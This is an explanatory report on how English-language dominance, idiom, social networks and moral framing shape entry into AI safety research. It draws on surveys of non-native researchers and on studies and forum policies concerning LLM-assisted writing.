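# English-language dominance and cultural barriers to entering AI safety research

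## Why does AI safety work in English, and how do people enter it?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes technical questions, such as how to train a model to do what its designers intend, and legal ones, such as what a company should have to show before it releases a model. Most of the field's writing, teaching and hiring happens in English, and much of its vocabulary comes from two communities that grew up mainly in the United States and Britain. Someone whose first language is Portuguese or Hindi, and who has had no contact with either community, can face several obstacles to entering the field, only some of which involve language.

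### Two senses of "AI safety"

People use the term "AI safety" in two different ways, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as AI-assisted bioterrorism. On the narrower Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future advanced systems. (They also discuss a third conception, less relevant here, that admits only the methods of safety engineering.) They think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but speak and act according to the narrow one.

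The choice of definition matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, a discipline's boundary shapes what its members read, who works with whom, and whom politicians consult as experts. For example, a computer scientist in Lagos who studies how chatbots repeat medical falsehoods in Yoruba would already be in the field under the broad definition, and the question would be why others in it don't include her. Under the narrow definition, she would not yet have entered the field. Any claim about how many people are "missing" from AI safety therefore depends on which definition is used.

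Framing is another, subtler barrier. Two papers can report much the same experiments on present-day models while only one ties the results to future, more capable systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the researchers who add that link will be the ones who already hold the narrow view, and they call this gatekeeping. That seems right, and it doesn't require bad faith, because a newcomer doesn't know that readers expect the extra paragraph.

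The obvious worry about the broad definition is that it would give catastrophic risks lower priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. But they suspect it would not come first, which is unlikely to reassure people who think advanced AI could kill everyone.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes another criticism of how the field is defined. It analyzed six years of accepted papers and found that AI safety's share grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics, while none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. This finding is less damning because a paper on the inner workings of a neural network has no particular reason to name any community, but a total absence is still hard to reconcile with a field that is broad in practice as well as in its definitions.

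### Vocabulary and origins

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend. Corrigibility means that a system does not resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down. Both words are hard to translate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, was an early source of money and people for AI safety. Many of its members hold some version of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. If future people matter and there could be a great many of them, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction looks very valuable. This is roughly how a movement with roots in fighting global poverty came to fund research on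 AI. The rationalist community, which gathered around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, discussed AI risk years before most computer scientists did.

The field's early institutions were also founded in the United States and Britain. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and it later settled in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. LessWrong opened in 2009, built largely on Yudkowsky's essays. The subject then moved into mainstream machine learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with setting the early technical agenda. The paper presented safety as a set of ordinary research problems. The leading machine learning conferences publish in English, regardless of where authors live.

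AI safety got its English from machine-learning research and from online forums, and the two require different kinds of writing. A machine-learning researcher in Beijing or São Paulo already writes conference papers in English, in a fairly fixed format. Years of writing papers don't prepare them for the forums, where people post long, informal essays and quick comments full of in-jokes and half-explained references.

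### How many people, and where

Organizations devoted to AI safety, roughly in the narrow sense, employ on the order of a thousand people worldwide. Any total is uncertain because some university researchers work on AI safety without using the label. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) wrote, more as an image than a count, that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

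Counts of papers are firmer. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning classifier to pick out AI safety articles under a very broad definition. Its country table, ETO's *AI safety*, gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
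| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 |

These counts are limited evidence about the effect of language. Japan produced fewer articles than Australia (1,186), which has about a fifth of Japan's population, but the two countries differ in many ways besides their use of English. Germany produced slightly more articles than Britain, though Britain has more of the most-cited ones (313 to 264).

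ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts. This excludes work published solely in Chinese, so China's 12% is probably too low. That earlier analysis, for 2018 to 2023, found about 45,000 safety articles, some 2% of all AI research, and put the American share at 30%. The fall to 21% can't be a real decline, because 30% of 45,000 is 13,500 articles, more than the later table lists for the US, even though its window drops a year with few articles and adds a much busier one. ETO most likely changed its classifier or its data in between, so the shares are better treated as estimates with wide margins of error.

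Governments and laboratories outside the West also take part in AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is written in English, though its contributors come from Shanghai AI Lab, India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, and the AI safety institutes of Japan and Korea, as well as from Oxford and the Center for AI Safety.

No one seems to have counted AI safety researchers by first language. Country of affiliation is a poor substitute, since a doctoral student from Chengdu who works at Carnegie Mellon is counted under the United States. Surveys don't provide that count either. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reported that its sample of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics skewed "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). But the team recruited mainly through one international conference, so the skew may reflect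 who could attend as much as who works in the field.

### The usual route in

A typical newcomer reads for a while, takes a course, publishes a piece of writing, goes to some events, wins a fellowship and then looks for a job. Many people skip steps or take them in a different order. This account relies mostly on the programs' own descriptions, which are good evidence of what they ask for but don't show who gave up.

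People entering AI safety start with a lot of reading. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established mentors, advises prospective applicants to study introductory courses and a textbook on machine-learning safety. It also recommends the career guide and podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that came out of effective altruism. All of this material is in English. Patient readers who are less fluent can get through it with a dictionary, but it takes them longer.

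People who enter the field through a course also need to speak with others. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, hundreds of whom now work on making AI go well. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a free, 30-hour technical course that runs online across time zones. In each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call. BlueDot states no language requirement for participants, but a person who can't follow a group conversation in English will get little from the call. *Why facilitate?*, a 2025 notice from AI Safety Fundamentals, the site for BlueDot's courses, told people applying to lead discussions that they must "be fluent in English".

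Even a local, in-person group in a Spanish-speaking city may expect participants to know English. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) runs a 13-week course in which participants study BlueDot's material at home and discuss it in person on Friday afternoons. BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* asks applicants for "a good level of English", presumably because the readings are in English.

Many newcomers show what they can do through public writing. BlueDot has offered a five-day course, with 20 places a round, in which students turn what they have learned into a published article. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* presents writing as a way to demonstrate expertise to potential employers and collaborators. Writing for this purpose requires much stronger English, because strangers will judge both the ideas and the prose, probably without separating them. At workshops and conferences,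 newcomers instead need to speak English comfortably enough to explain an idea in casual conversation and be remembered for it.

Fellowships are the most selective step into the field, and they turn away most applicants, including native English speakers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertised 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and travel, and said that about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension. People of any nationality could apply. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for the United States, and its *Frequently asked questions* says it can probably place people in London if they have trouble entering the country. MATS also strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because much of the program's value comes from daily contact with the rest of the cohort, and that contact is in English.

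Roughly half of MATS fellows are international, which is evidence against any claim that people from abroad can't enter the field. But that figure includes Canadians as well as Brazilians, so it is little help in judging language barriers. Without knowing who applied, nobody outside the program can work out whether non-native English speakers (people whose first language isn't English, however fluent they are) get in at a lower rate.

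The last step is getting a job, and BlueDot says it introduces promising participants to hiring managers. It says its alumni work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others. Interviews and daily work at these employers are mostly in English. A researcher at Shanghai AI Lab or the Japan AI Safety Institute may have entered the field by another route, such as a local university, without knowing of BlueDot.

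### Four barriers

"Language and culture" lumps together at least four obstacles, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Language proficiency is how well a person reads, writes, understands and speaks English. Editing, translation and practice all help with it. Idiom is the field's shared vocabulary and way of arguing, such as putting probabilities on beliefs or opening an essay with a note on how confident the writer is in it. A Scottish barrister with flawless English would still find her first LessWrong post peculiar, while a Polish mathematician who has read the forum since school may write the idiom perfectly but speak with a strong accent. Glossaries and plainer writing would help the barrister, but grammar lessons would not.

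People rely on social networks to hear about workshops before the deadline and to find friends willing to read their drafts. These networks are densest where the field's employers, funders and events cluster, mainly in the Bay Area and London. Translating textbooks doesn't help people whose obstacle is a lack of contacts.

Moral framing means the moral, legal or political terms in which someone presents a risk. A reader may fully understand an argument about the value of the far future and still be unmoved, or suspicious of people who seem to care more about the far future than about her city. The same model failure might interest her if it were presented as a question of consumer protection or of what a state owes its citizens.

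In practice the barriers run together, since people pick up idiom largely from friends who already have it.

### One applicant, several explanations

Suppose Linh, an engineer in Da Nang, Vietnam, applies for a fellowship and is rejected. She reads English well but writes it slowly. She also can't afford to take three months off work to build a portfolio before applying, she would need a visa, and no AI safety employer has an office within a thousand kilometers of her home. With so many barriers, it's hard to tell whether English kept her out.

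There is no sensible way to assign language a fixed share of the blame when someone fails to enter AI safety because of several barriers. Suppose a candidate needs English, money, a visa and an employer, and has an independent 50% chance of clearing each hurdle. Her chance of entering the field is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. Perfect English would double that to one in eight, which is a large gain, but she would still fail seven times out of eight. Paying her rent would also have doubled her original chance, as would a passport that needed no visa, so any of the hurdles could equally be called the one that stopped her.

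Real hurdles aren't independent, which makes the effect of English harder to measure. Families who can pay for good English teaching can often also support a daughter through some unpaid months, so a simple comparison of fluent and less fluent applicants would attribute some of the effect of money to English. An experiment could separate the two by giving reviewers the same application in polished and unpolished English and comparing the scores. But this would test only the selection stage. If Linh had read "a good level of English" in a course description two years earlier and decided the course wasn't for her, no fellowship would have a record of her.

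## What does working in a second language cost a researcher?

The best measurements of how working in a second language affects researchers come from outside AI safety. Ecologists, biologists and philosophers have surveyed their own colleagues, and a few researchers have run small experiments on whether reviewers mark down awkward prose. None of these studies sampled AI safety researchers or fellowship applicants, so applying their results to someone like Linh requires some argument. Most of the figures also describe work done without large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write, edit and translate text, so they are best treated as a baseline.

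### Who answered

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 researchers in ecology, conservation biology and neighboring fields during 2021. All had published at least one English-language paper as first author. The team grouped them by nationality, using an international ranking of countries' English proficiency. Japanese, Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers formed the low-proficiency group, Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian researchers the moderate one, and British and Nigerian researchers the comparison group. Each group included richer and poorer countries, which helped separate the effect of English from that of national wealth. The grouping is crude because it ignores individual proficiency, so a Japanese ecologist who went to school in Boston would still count as low-proficiency.

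Ramírez-Castañeda (2020), in *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, asked 49 Colombian biologists, all with doctorates or working toward them, how long a paper took them in English and in Spanish. Each person's time in one language is compared with their own time in the other, so differences in talent or funding between countries don't affect the comparison.

Philosophers are probably the closest match for people who do conceptual AI safety work, which consists largely of arguing in prose about future systems. *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy* (Peters, Cimendereli et al., 2025) analyzed answers from 1,615 philosophers in 68 countries, about four-fifths of them non-native speakers. Respondents rated their own English on the standard European scale, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient).

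### Reading and writing

Slower reading is the most consistent disadvantage. Among ecologists who had published only one English-language paper, Amano and colleagues found that the moderate-proficiency group took 46.6% longer than native speakers to read an article, and the low-proficiency group took 90.8% longer. That is about 21 and 40 extra minutes on an article that takes a native speaker roughly 45. Both groups estimated that they would read the same article in their own language in less time than the native speakers had needed, so they aren't slow readers in general.

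Peters and colleagues found a similar pattern among philosophers. Their average times, adjusted for academic position, region and the importance of the native language to a person's career, were:

| English level | Reading one article (hours) | First draft of a paper (months) | Preparing one talk (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 1.49 | 5.26 | 6.52 |
| C1–C2 (high) | 1.85 | 4.87 | 7.14 |
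| B2 (intermediate) | 2.73 | 4.25 | 12.61 |
| A1–B1 (low) | 3.17 | 5.31 | 12.41 |

The bottom row is based on only 71 people. Across all levels, non-native speakers took about 34% longer to read an article. *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy*, a blog summary by Peters, Inarimori and colleagues, reports that they took twice as long, but the paper supports that only for the weakest group. Reading time also rose the more a person's first language differed from English, reaching about 69% extra for Japanese speakers.

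The evidence on writing is less clear. The moderate group of ecologists took 50.6% longer than native speakers to write a first draft, but the low group took only 29.8% longer. This may be because the people who found English hardest had never published in it and so did not qualify for the survey. Neither gap remained among researchers with many papers. The Colombian biologists estimated that an average paper took 211 hours in English and 115 in Spanish, but only 4% of their papers were in Spanish or Portuguese, so for many of them the Spanish figure must have been a guess.

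Philosophers' reported drafting times did not differ significantly between native and non-native speakers, and if anything the non-native speakers finished sooner. Peters and colleagues suspect that non-native speakers stop at a rougher draft and leave the polishing to proofreaders or software. The question may also have been too coarse to detect a difference, because it covered the research as well as the writing and took answers in months. The Colombians' extra 97 hours come to about 14 working days, which could easily go unnoticed in a five-month project.

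Of the Colombian researchers, 94% had asked someone to edit their English as a favor and 59% had paid for editing. Ramírez-Castañeda found that publishers charged between a quarter and a half of a doctoral researcher's monthly salary to edit or translate an article. In the larger survey, Japanese ecologists tended to pay for editing, while Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian ecologists tended to ask for it as a favor. Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers did neither for most of their papers, presumably because they couldn't afford it. The Colombians from better-off families also had better English, so researchers who needed more editing often had less money to pay for it.

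### Rejection, talks and silence

Among ecologists with one English-language paper, 38.1% of the moderate group and 35.9% of the low group said that a journal had rejected a paper of theirs because of its English, compared with 14.4% of native speakers. The gap was wider for requests to improve the English during revision, which about 42% of each non-native group received often or more, compared with 3.4% of native speakers. Fewer philosophers reported language rejections, 22.4% of non-native speakers and 6.8% of native speakers, but the ratio between the two groups was about as large.

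Non-native speakers take longer to prepare talks in English, and among ecologists the extra time did not shrink with experience. The moderate group needed 93.7% more time than native speakers and the low group 38.0% more. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish ecologists often or always skipped English-language conferences because they lacked confidence in their English, and about half avoided giving talks. A third of the Colombian biologists had stopped going to international conferences that required talks in English.

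Among philosophers, 65% of non-native speakers had at some point held back a question at an English-language event because of their English, compared with 16% of native speakers. At the C1–C2 level the figure was still about 60%, even though those philosophers took barely longer than native speakers to prepare a talk. Nearly half of them had also felt ridiculed or taken less seriously because of their English. Better English clearly reduces the extra hours, but it seems to do much less to give people the confidence to speak up.

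Kiichi Inarimori, one of the philosophers who ran the survey, was considered a strong English speaker at a Japanese university but was the least fluent participant at a European summer school. Sitian Liu, a colleague in China, said that Chinese readers often blame themselves when an English text is unclear, whereas they may blame the writer when the text is in Chinese.

### A doctoral student's year

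Amano and colleagues converted their reading figures into a yearly total by assuming 200 articles a year, the average for university faculty in the United States. Suppose a doctoral student with middling English reads that many, writes one paper and gives two talks. The extra time looks roughly like this:

| Task | Number in a year | Extra time for each | Extra hours in the year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
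| Reading articles | 200 | 21–40 minutes | 71–134 | Amano and colleagues |
| Writing a paper | 1 | 97 hours | 97 | Ramírez-Castañeda |
| Preparing talks | 2 | 6 hours | 12 | Peters and colleagues, B2 level |
| Total | | | 180–243 | |

The extra time adds up to 26 to 35 working days of seven hours each, or five to seven weeks, which a native speaker could use to run another experiment.

The budget combines data from ecologists, Colombian biologists and philosophers, so only its rough size is reliable. A student who read 100 articles would lose 21 to 25 days. Based on the philosophers' figures, a student with C1–C2 English would lose about 22 minutes per article, or around ten days for 200 articles, and no measurable time on drafts or talks. The writing estimate is the least reliable because it comes from 49 people whose answers varied enormously. But the budget leaves out editing fees, extra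 rounds of revision and whatever a person loses by not attending a conference.

### Do reviewers mark down rough English?

A researcher who blames a rejection on English may be mistaken, because the reviewer may have disliked the study and only mentioned the grammar in passing. The applied linguist Ken Hyland has called linguistic injustice in academic publishing a myth, citing a lack of direct evidence. Settling the question would require an experiment that gives reviewers the same content in smooth and rough English, like the one suggested earlier for Linh's application.

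In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) tested whether rough English affects how reviewers judge research, using four conference abstracts on speech and language. Native Chinese speakers translated the abstracts into Chinese and back, and the team edited the resulting rough versions to preserve the content and keep them understandable. In one rough version, "development of tone in bilingual children" became "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars who knew nothing about the authors gave the rough versions lower marks for scientific quality.

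That result is fragile. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, while another 16 rated some, and because of a set-up error, half the participants were given no rough versions. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = .048, where the usual cutoff is .05), and it was no longer significant when the team left out incomplete responses (p = .184). Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the findings statistically inconclusive.

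There is firmer evidence that writing quality matters in general. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers from 22 economics doctoral students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, never both versions of the same paper, without being told about the editing. They were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, and the benefit was larger for papers that were badly written to begin with.

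The editors also rearranged introductions and cut clutter, so Feld and colleagues measured the value of clear writing in general, not just native-sounding grammar. A native speaker with a muddled introduction would presumably have benefited too. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, which is closer to screening applications than to full peer review.

Reviewers in AI research may have a separate bias against papers about languages other than English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) reports biased remarks in 14.79% of reviews of natural language processing papers about a single non-English language, compared with 0.37% for papers about English. An LLM flagged the remarks, so the exact rates are uncertain. This bias concerns a paper's subject, so an American working on Hindi would face it too.

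### How far to trust the surveys

Respondents estimated their own times. Amano and colleagues asked about each person's latest paper and talk, which people remember better than a typical one, but the estimates for working in a first language were hypothetical. People who have heard for years that English is their weak point may also overstate how much it hinders them. Those with a grievance are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and anyone who saw the philosophers' call for respondents, Daily Nous' *Doing Philosophy in English* (2024), knew the topic before starting.

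Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. The surveys mainly reached people who were still in research, and the ecologists had to have already published in English. A student who gave up after struggling with the literature for two years would be missing from the data. It's hard to say which errors are larger, so the estimates of hours could be too high or too low. The evidence on avoidance is better than it looks, however, because only the person who held back a question can report it.

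The ecologists in Amano's survey answered before ChatGPT existed and made little use of machine translation. The philosophers answered in late 2024, when non-native speakers were much more likely than native speakers to use AI tools to understand articles. The philosophers' reading times exclude the use of translation tools, so they still work as a baseline, but their drafting times may include help from a chatbot.

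### Which costs carry over to AI safety

The extra reading effort should carry over to AI safety, and it may be greater for people who follow the field's forums. The Colombian biologists had no more trouble with figures or technical terms in English than in Spanish, but they had more trouble with the running text. Plots and equations help readers through a machine-learning paper, while a long forum essay is nearly all running text. If the philosophers' ratios hold, a two-hour reading assignment for an introductory course would take about two and a half hours at the C1–C2 level and more than three and a half at B2, which is extra time that someone with a full-time job may not have.

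The disadvantage in live discussion probably carries over to AI safety as well. People who can break into a fast conversation get more out of BlueDot's two-hour video calls and the daily contact that MATS values so highly. A discussion leader can easily mistake a participant's hesitation for a lack of ideas. In Utrecht University's *Non-native English speakers face significant disadvantages in the humanities*, Peters says the difficulties likely extend to many other humanities fields. Conceptual alignment work depends on spoken argument as those fields do, while an engineer who can point to code or a graph has an easier time.

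Written applications resemble the economists' quick screening because a busy reader has to judge a stranger from a few pages. Clearer prose should help there too, but the 8.4-point gain comes from conference decisions and may not hold for a fellowship that rejects most applicants. Correcting an application's grammar also won't give it the style of reasoning the reader expects.

Journal rejections and editing bills should matter less in AI safety, because much of the field's writing appears on forums, where authors can publish without a journal editor's approval. But forum readers can stop reading, and they don't send the author a report explaining why. Long formal talks are also a smaller part of a newcomer's work in AI safety than of a philosopher's.

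Of the non-native philosophers, 88% said that using English so much had at some point made it harder for them to discuss philosophy in their own language. Peters, who grew up in East Berlin, often freezes when German-speaking colleagues ask about his research. AI safety researchers who learned the subject entirely in English may well have the same trouble when they go home and try to teach it, which could affect the field's spread to other countries.

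## Do language models and machine translation remove those costs?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection has been able to get their writing copy-edited cheaply. Studies of preprints and biomedical papers suggest that researchers publish more once they use LLMs, with larger gains outside English-speaking countries. None of these studies examined AI safety researchers. Evidence on how readers treat LLM-assisted prose, some of it from the field's own forums, is less encouraging.

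### Who publishes more

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other subjects), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The team excluded core AI fields from its calculations of output because AI research was growing so fast.

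To detect LLM use, they took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often different words appeared in the two versions. They then scored each later abstract by how closely its vocabulary resembled the rewritten ones. An author's first abstract above a threshold marked that person as an adopter from then on. Finally, they compared adopters' monthly output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using LLMs. The estimated increases were:

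| Group of adopters | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

(The main text of the paper gives 43.0% instead of 37.7% for the Asian group on arXiv. A caption assigns that higher figure to East Asian names regardless of location.)

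If the bioRxiv figures are right, a biologist in Seoul who would have posted four preprints would post seven or eight with an LLM's help, while a colleague in Leeds would post five or six. But Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that LLMs caused the increase. They date adoption by a preprint that their detector flags, so the date may coincide with a busy period. A person who posts ten preprints also has ten chances to be flagged. And the study counts papers, which is weak evidence of how many of the extra hours in the doctoral student's year an LLM saves.

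Names are a weak guide to native language. A Korean American who grew up in Chicago is grouped under Asian names, and a Finn working in Edinburgh is grouped under Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, though only the Finn writes in a second language. Random mislabeling makes the groups look more alike than they are. If LLMs raised output by 90% for non-native speakers and 40% for native speakers, and 15% of each group were mislabeled, the measured gains would be 82.5% and 47.5%, a gap of 35 points instead of 50.

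Other errors could exaggerate the gap. If universities in some Asian countries reward the number of papers more heavily, researchers there may use the same time saved to write more papers. But bioRxiv was the only site where researchers with Asian names gained significantly more in Asia than in English-speaking countries, which counts against this explanation. Language is therefore a plausible reason for much of the difference, but the data can't confirm it.

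In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers, grouping authors by the country of their institution. From 2021 to 2024, the share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. The 2021 figures must be mostly measurement error, because very few scientists were writing with LLMs then. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Liu and colleagues estimated that the share rose about two percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries.

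That average covers large differences between countries. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the share rose by 10.2 points in papers from China but only 3.5 in papers from the Netherlands, which has the best adult English of the countries ranked. In English-speaking countries, junior and little-cited first authors increased their LLM use more than established ones did. In other countries, the two groups hardly differed. This fits the idea that people there use LLMs mainly to help with English, although Liu and colleagues couldn't see who wrote which part of a paper.

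### What the polished prose looks like

LLMs change a text's style as well as its grammar. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines 21.36 million abstracts published from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 the vocabulary became denser and the words longer, while sentences became shorter and simpler. The change was stronger among authors in China and Japan than in Germany or France, whose languages are closer to English.

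To check whether LLMs could produce this pattern, Lin and colleagues asked ChatGPT to polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. The edited versions shifted in the same direction, as they did with other models and instructions. Abstracts by native speakers changed in a similar way. Differences between the two groups' writing mostly remained after polishing, which suggests that an LLM doesn't simply turn a Chinese researcher's English into an American's. The program that sorted authors by ethnicity was about 85% accurate and couldn't identify who had grown up speaking English.

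Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured how much researchers' first languages still show in their English. They trained models to guess from a computational linguistics abstract which of eight language groups its authors belonged to. The better model was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Most of the decline came between Google's release of its neural translation system in 2016 and the release of ChatGPT. The later drop was not statistically significant.

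Utami and Sasano tested only 50 papers for each language and period, and they labeled authors by name and affiliation. Even so, their result makes it unlikely that LLMs have already erased the traces of a writer's first language. A human reviewer would presumably notice fewer of these traces than a trained model does.

### Polish loses its value

Good prose used to be some evidence of care, because it took effort. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. This doesn't show that LLMs made any of the papers worse, since authors with weak results may rely on them more.

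Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer use writing as a guide will rely on an author's reputation and institution instead. That would disadvantage Linh, the engineer in Da Nang, whose application would have good grammar but list no famous university. The problem may extend to selection for courses and fellowships. A 2026 study of university applications reached the conclusion stated in its title, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*.

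Using LLMs as reviewers wouldn't remove the influence of language either. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reworded research papers while preserving their content, and the LLM-written reviews changed too.

### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong's March 2025 policy allowed established users to use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value, vouched for every statement and avoided the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. They also had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. A note at the top of the policy bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

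The moderators had a practical reason to be strict. They read each newcomer's first post before it appeared, and they were getting four or five LLM-written posts a day. They could give each new user only a few minutes, so they used style as a quick clue to whether an LLM had written the post.

A year later, in March 2026, LessWrong's moderators admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban on LLM use, which they had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Their new rule requires authors to put "LLM output" in a labelled block. This includes text an LLM wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text a person wrote but an LLM "substantially" edited. Authors may still use an LLM to find facts or develop arguments, as long as the wording is their own.

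Text that an LLM has only lightly edited needs no label. A moderator later explained that editing counts as light if the LLM suggests changes to a few scattered sentences, but not if it rewrites several in a row. Software rejects posts if the text outside the labelled blocks scores too high on an AI detector, and the moderators said they would lower the permitted score. Newcomers can use the blocks, but a first post made up largely of them is unlikely to get approval.

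The exemption for light editing helps people more the better their English already is. A grammar check may change one sentence in ten of a C2 speaker's draft but nearly every sentence of a B2 speaker's, in which case the B2 speaker's text needs a label. The rule's definitions also don't mention translation. On a plain reading, someone who writes an essay in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English would have to label all of it.

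The moderators justify the rule by arguing that readers want to know what the author believes. An LLM that smooths a sentence may add a qualifier or swap a word, and the author may not notice that the meaning has changed. This matters a great deal on a forum where people state how confident they are and expect others to question them about it. A writer with weaker English is also less likely to catch the change, so the argument applies most strongly to the people whom the rule inconveniences most.

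Some established users also worried about the new rule. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, dictates his drafts, uses Google's Gemini to tidy them based on samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He feared he would have to label several of his most popular posts. Moderators answered that those posts were fine, that the detector wouldn't have flagged them, and that anyone could ask them to check a heavily edited draft before publication. But a newcomer who is anxious about her English may not know about this offer or dare to use it.

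### The complaint, the reply and the dissent

In response to the 2025 policy, a reader asked whether anyone had considered non-native speakers. The reader had scored over 90 out of 120 on the TOEFL, a standard test of English for university applicants, and used LLMs to check grammar and technical terms. The ideas were the reader's own, but nobody could guarantee that the corrected text wouldn't look AI-generated.

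A moderator replied that LLMs may well have helped non-native speakers more than others, but that unequal effects didn't make the restriction wrong. At worst, it put people back where they had been before LLMs. Readers found much LLM prose so unpleasant that they stopped reading it, whether the model had supplied the ideas or only the words. An exception for non-native speakers would also force moderators to investigate each case. LessWrong had already refused such exceptions when people asked about second-language use.

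Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint and suggested risking some grammar mistakes or asking a person to read the draft. This commenter felt much less wary of using AI in their native language than in English, and asked the complainant to speak only for themselves. Two comments are too few to tell which view is more common, but they show that non-native speakers don't all want the same rule.

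The same person appears to have started a longer thread, *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, after moderators removed their comment about why people idealize foreign cultures. The poster had written the comment from experience and then run it through an LLM for grammar and phrasing. The poster now deletes anything that sounds too smooth and sometimes puts their own foreign-sounding quirks back in. One reader thought the removed comment was perfectly normal and quite smart. A professional editor said LLM-sounding prose put them off more than slightly broken English did, and suggested asking the model to correct only typos.

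That advice is sensible, but following it requires confidence in one's own sentences. The complainant tended to accept whatever the model changed because they assumed an LLM would never make a grammar mistake. This somewhat supports the moderators' worry that changes of meaning go unnoticed.

The moderator isn't quite right that the rule merely restores the old situation. In 2020, a non-native speaker could carefully write an unusually clean draft without arousing suspicion. Now the writer has to avoid both awkward English and English that sounds machine-written, and the second is harder to judge for someone who learned the language from textbooks. But the moderator has a good case that exceptions are a problem, because "English is my second language" is easy to write and someone with a few minutes per post can't check it.

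The EA Forum (2026), effective altruism's main discussion site, has a milder policy, dated July 3, 2026. It recommends that non-native speakers ask an LLM to correct their grammar, and it allows the model to redraft a whole post if the author explains this at the top. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, scans every post, and the site labels those with enough AI writing as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can dispute a label. The moderators expect the thresholds they chose to miss some posts that contain a little AI text.

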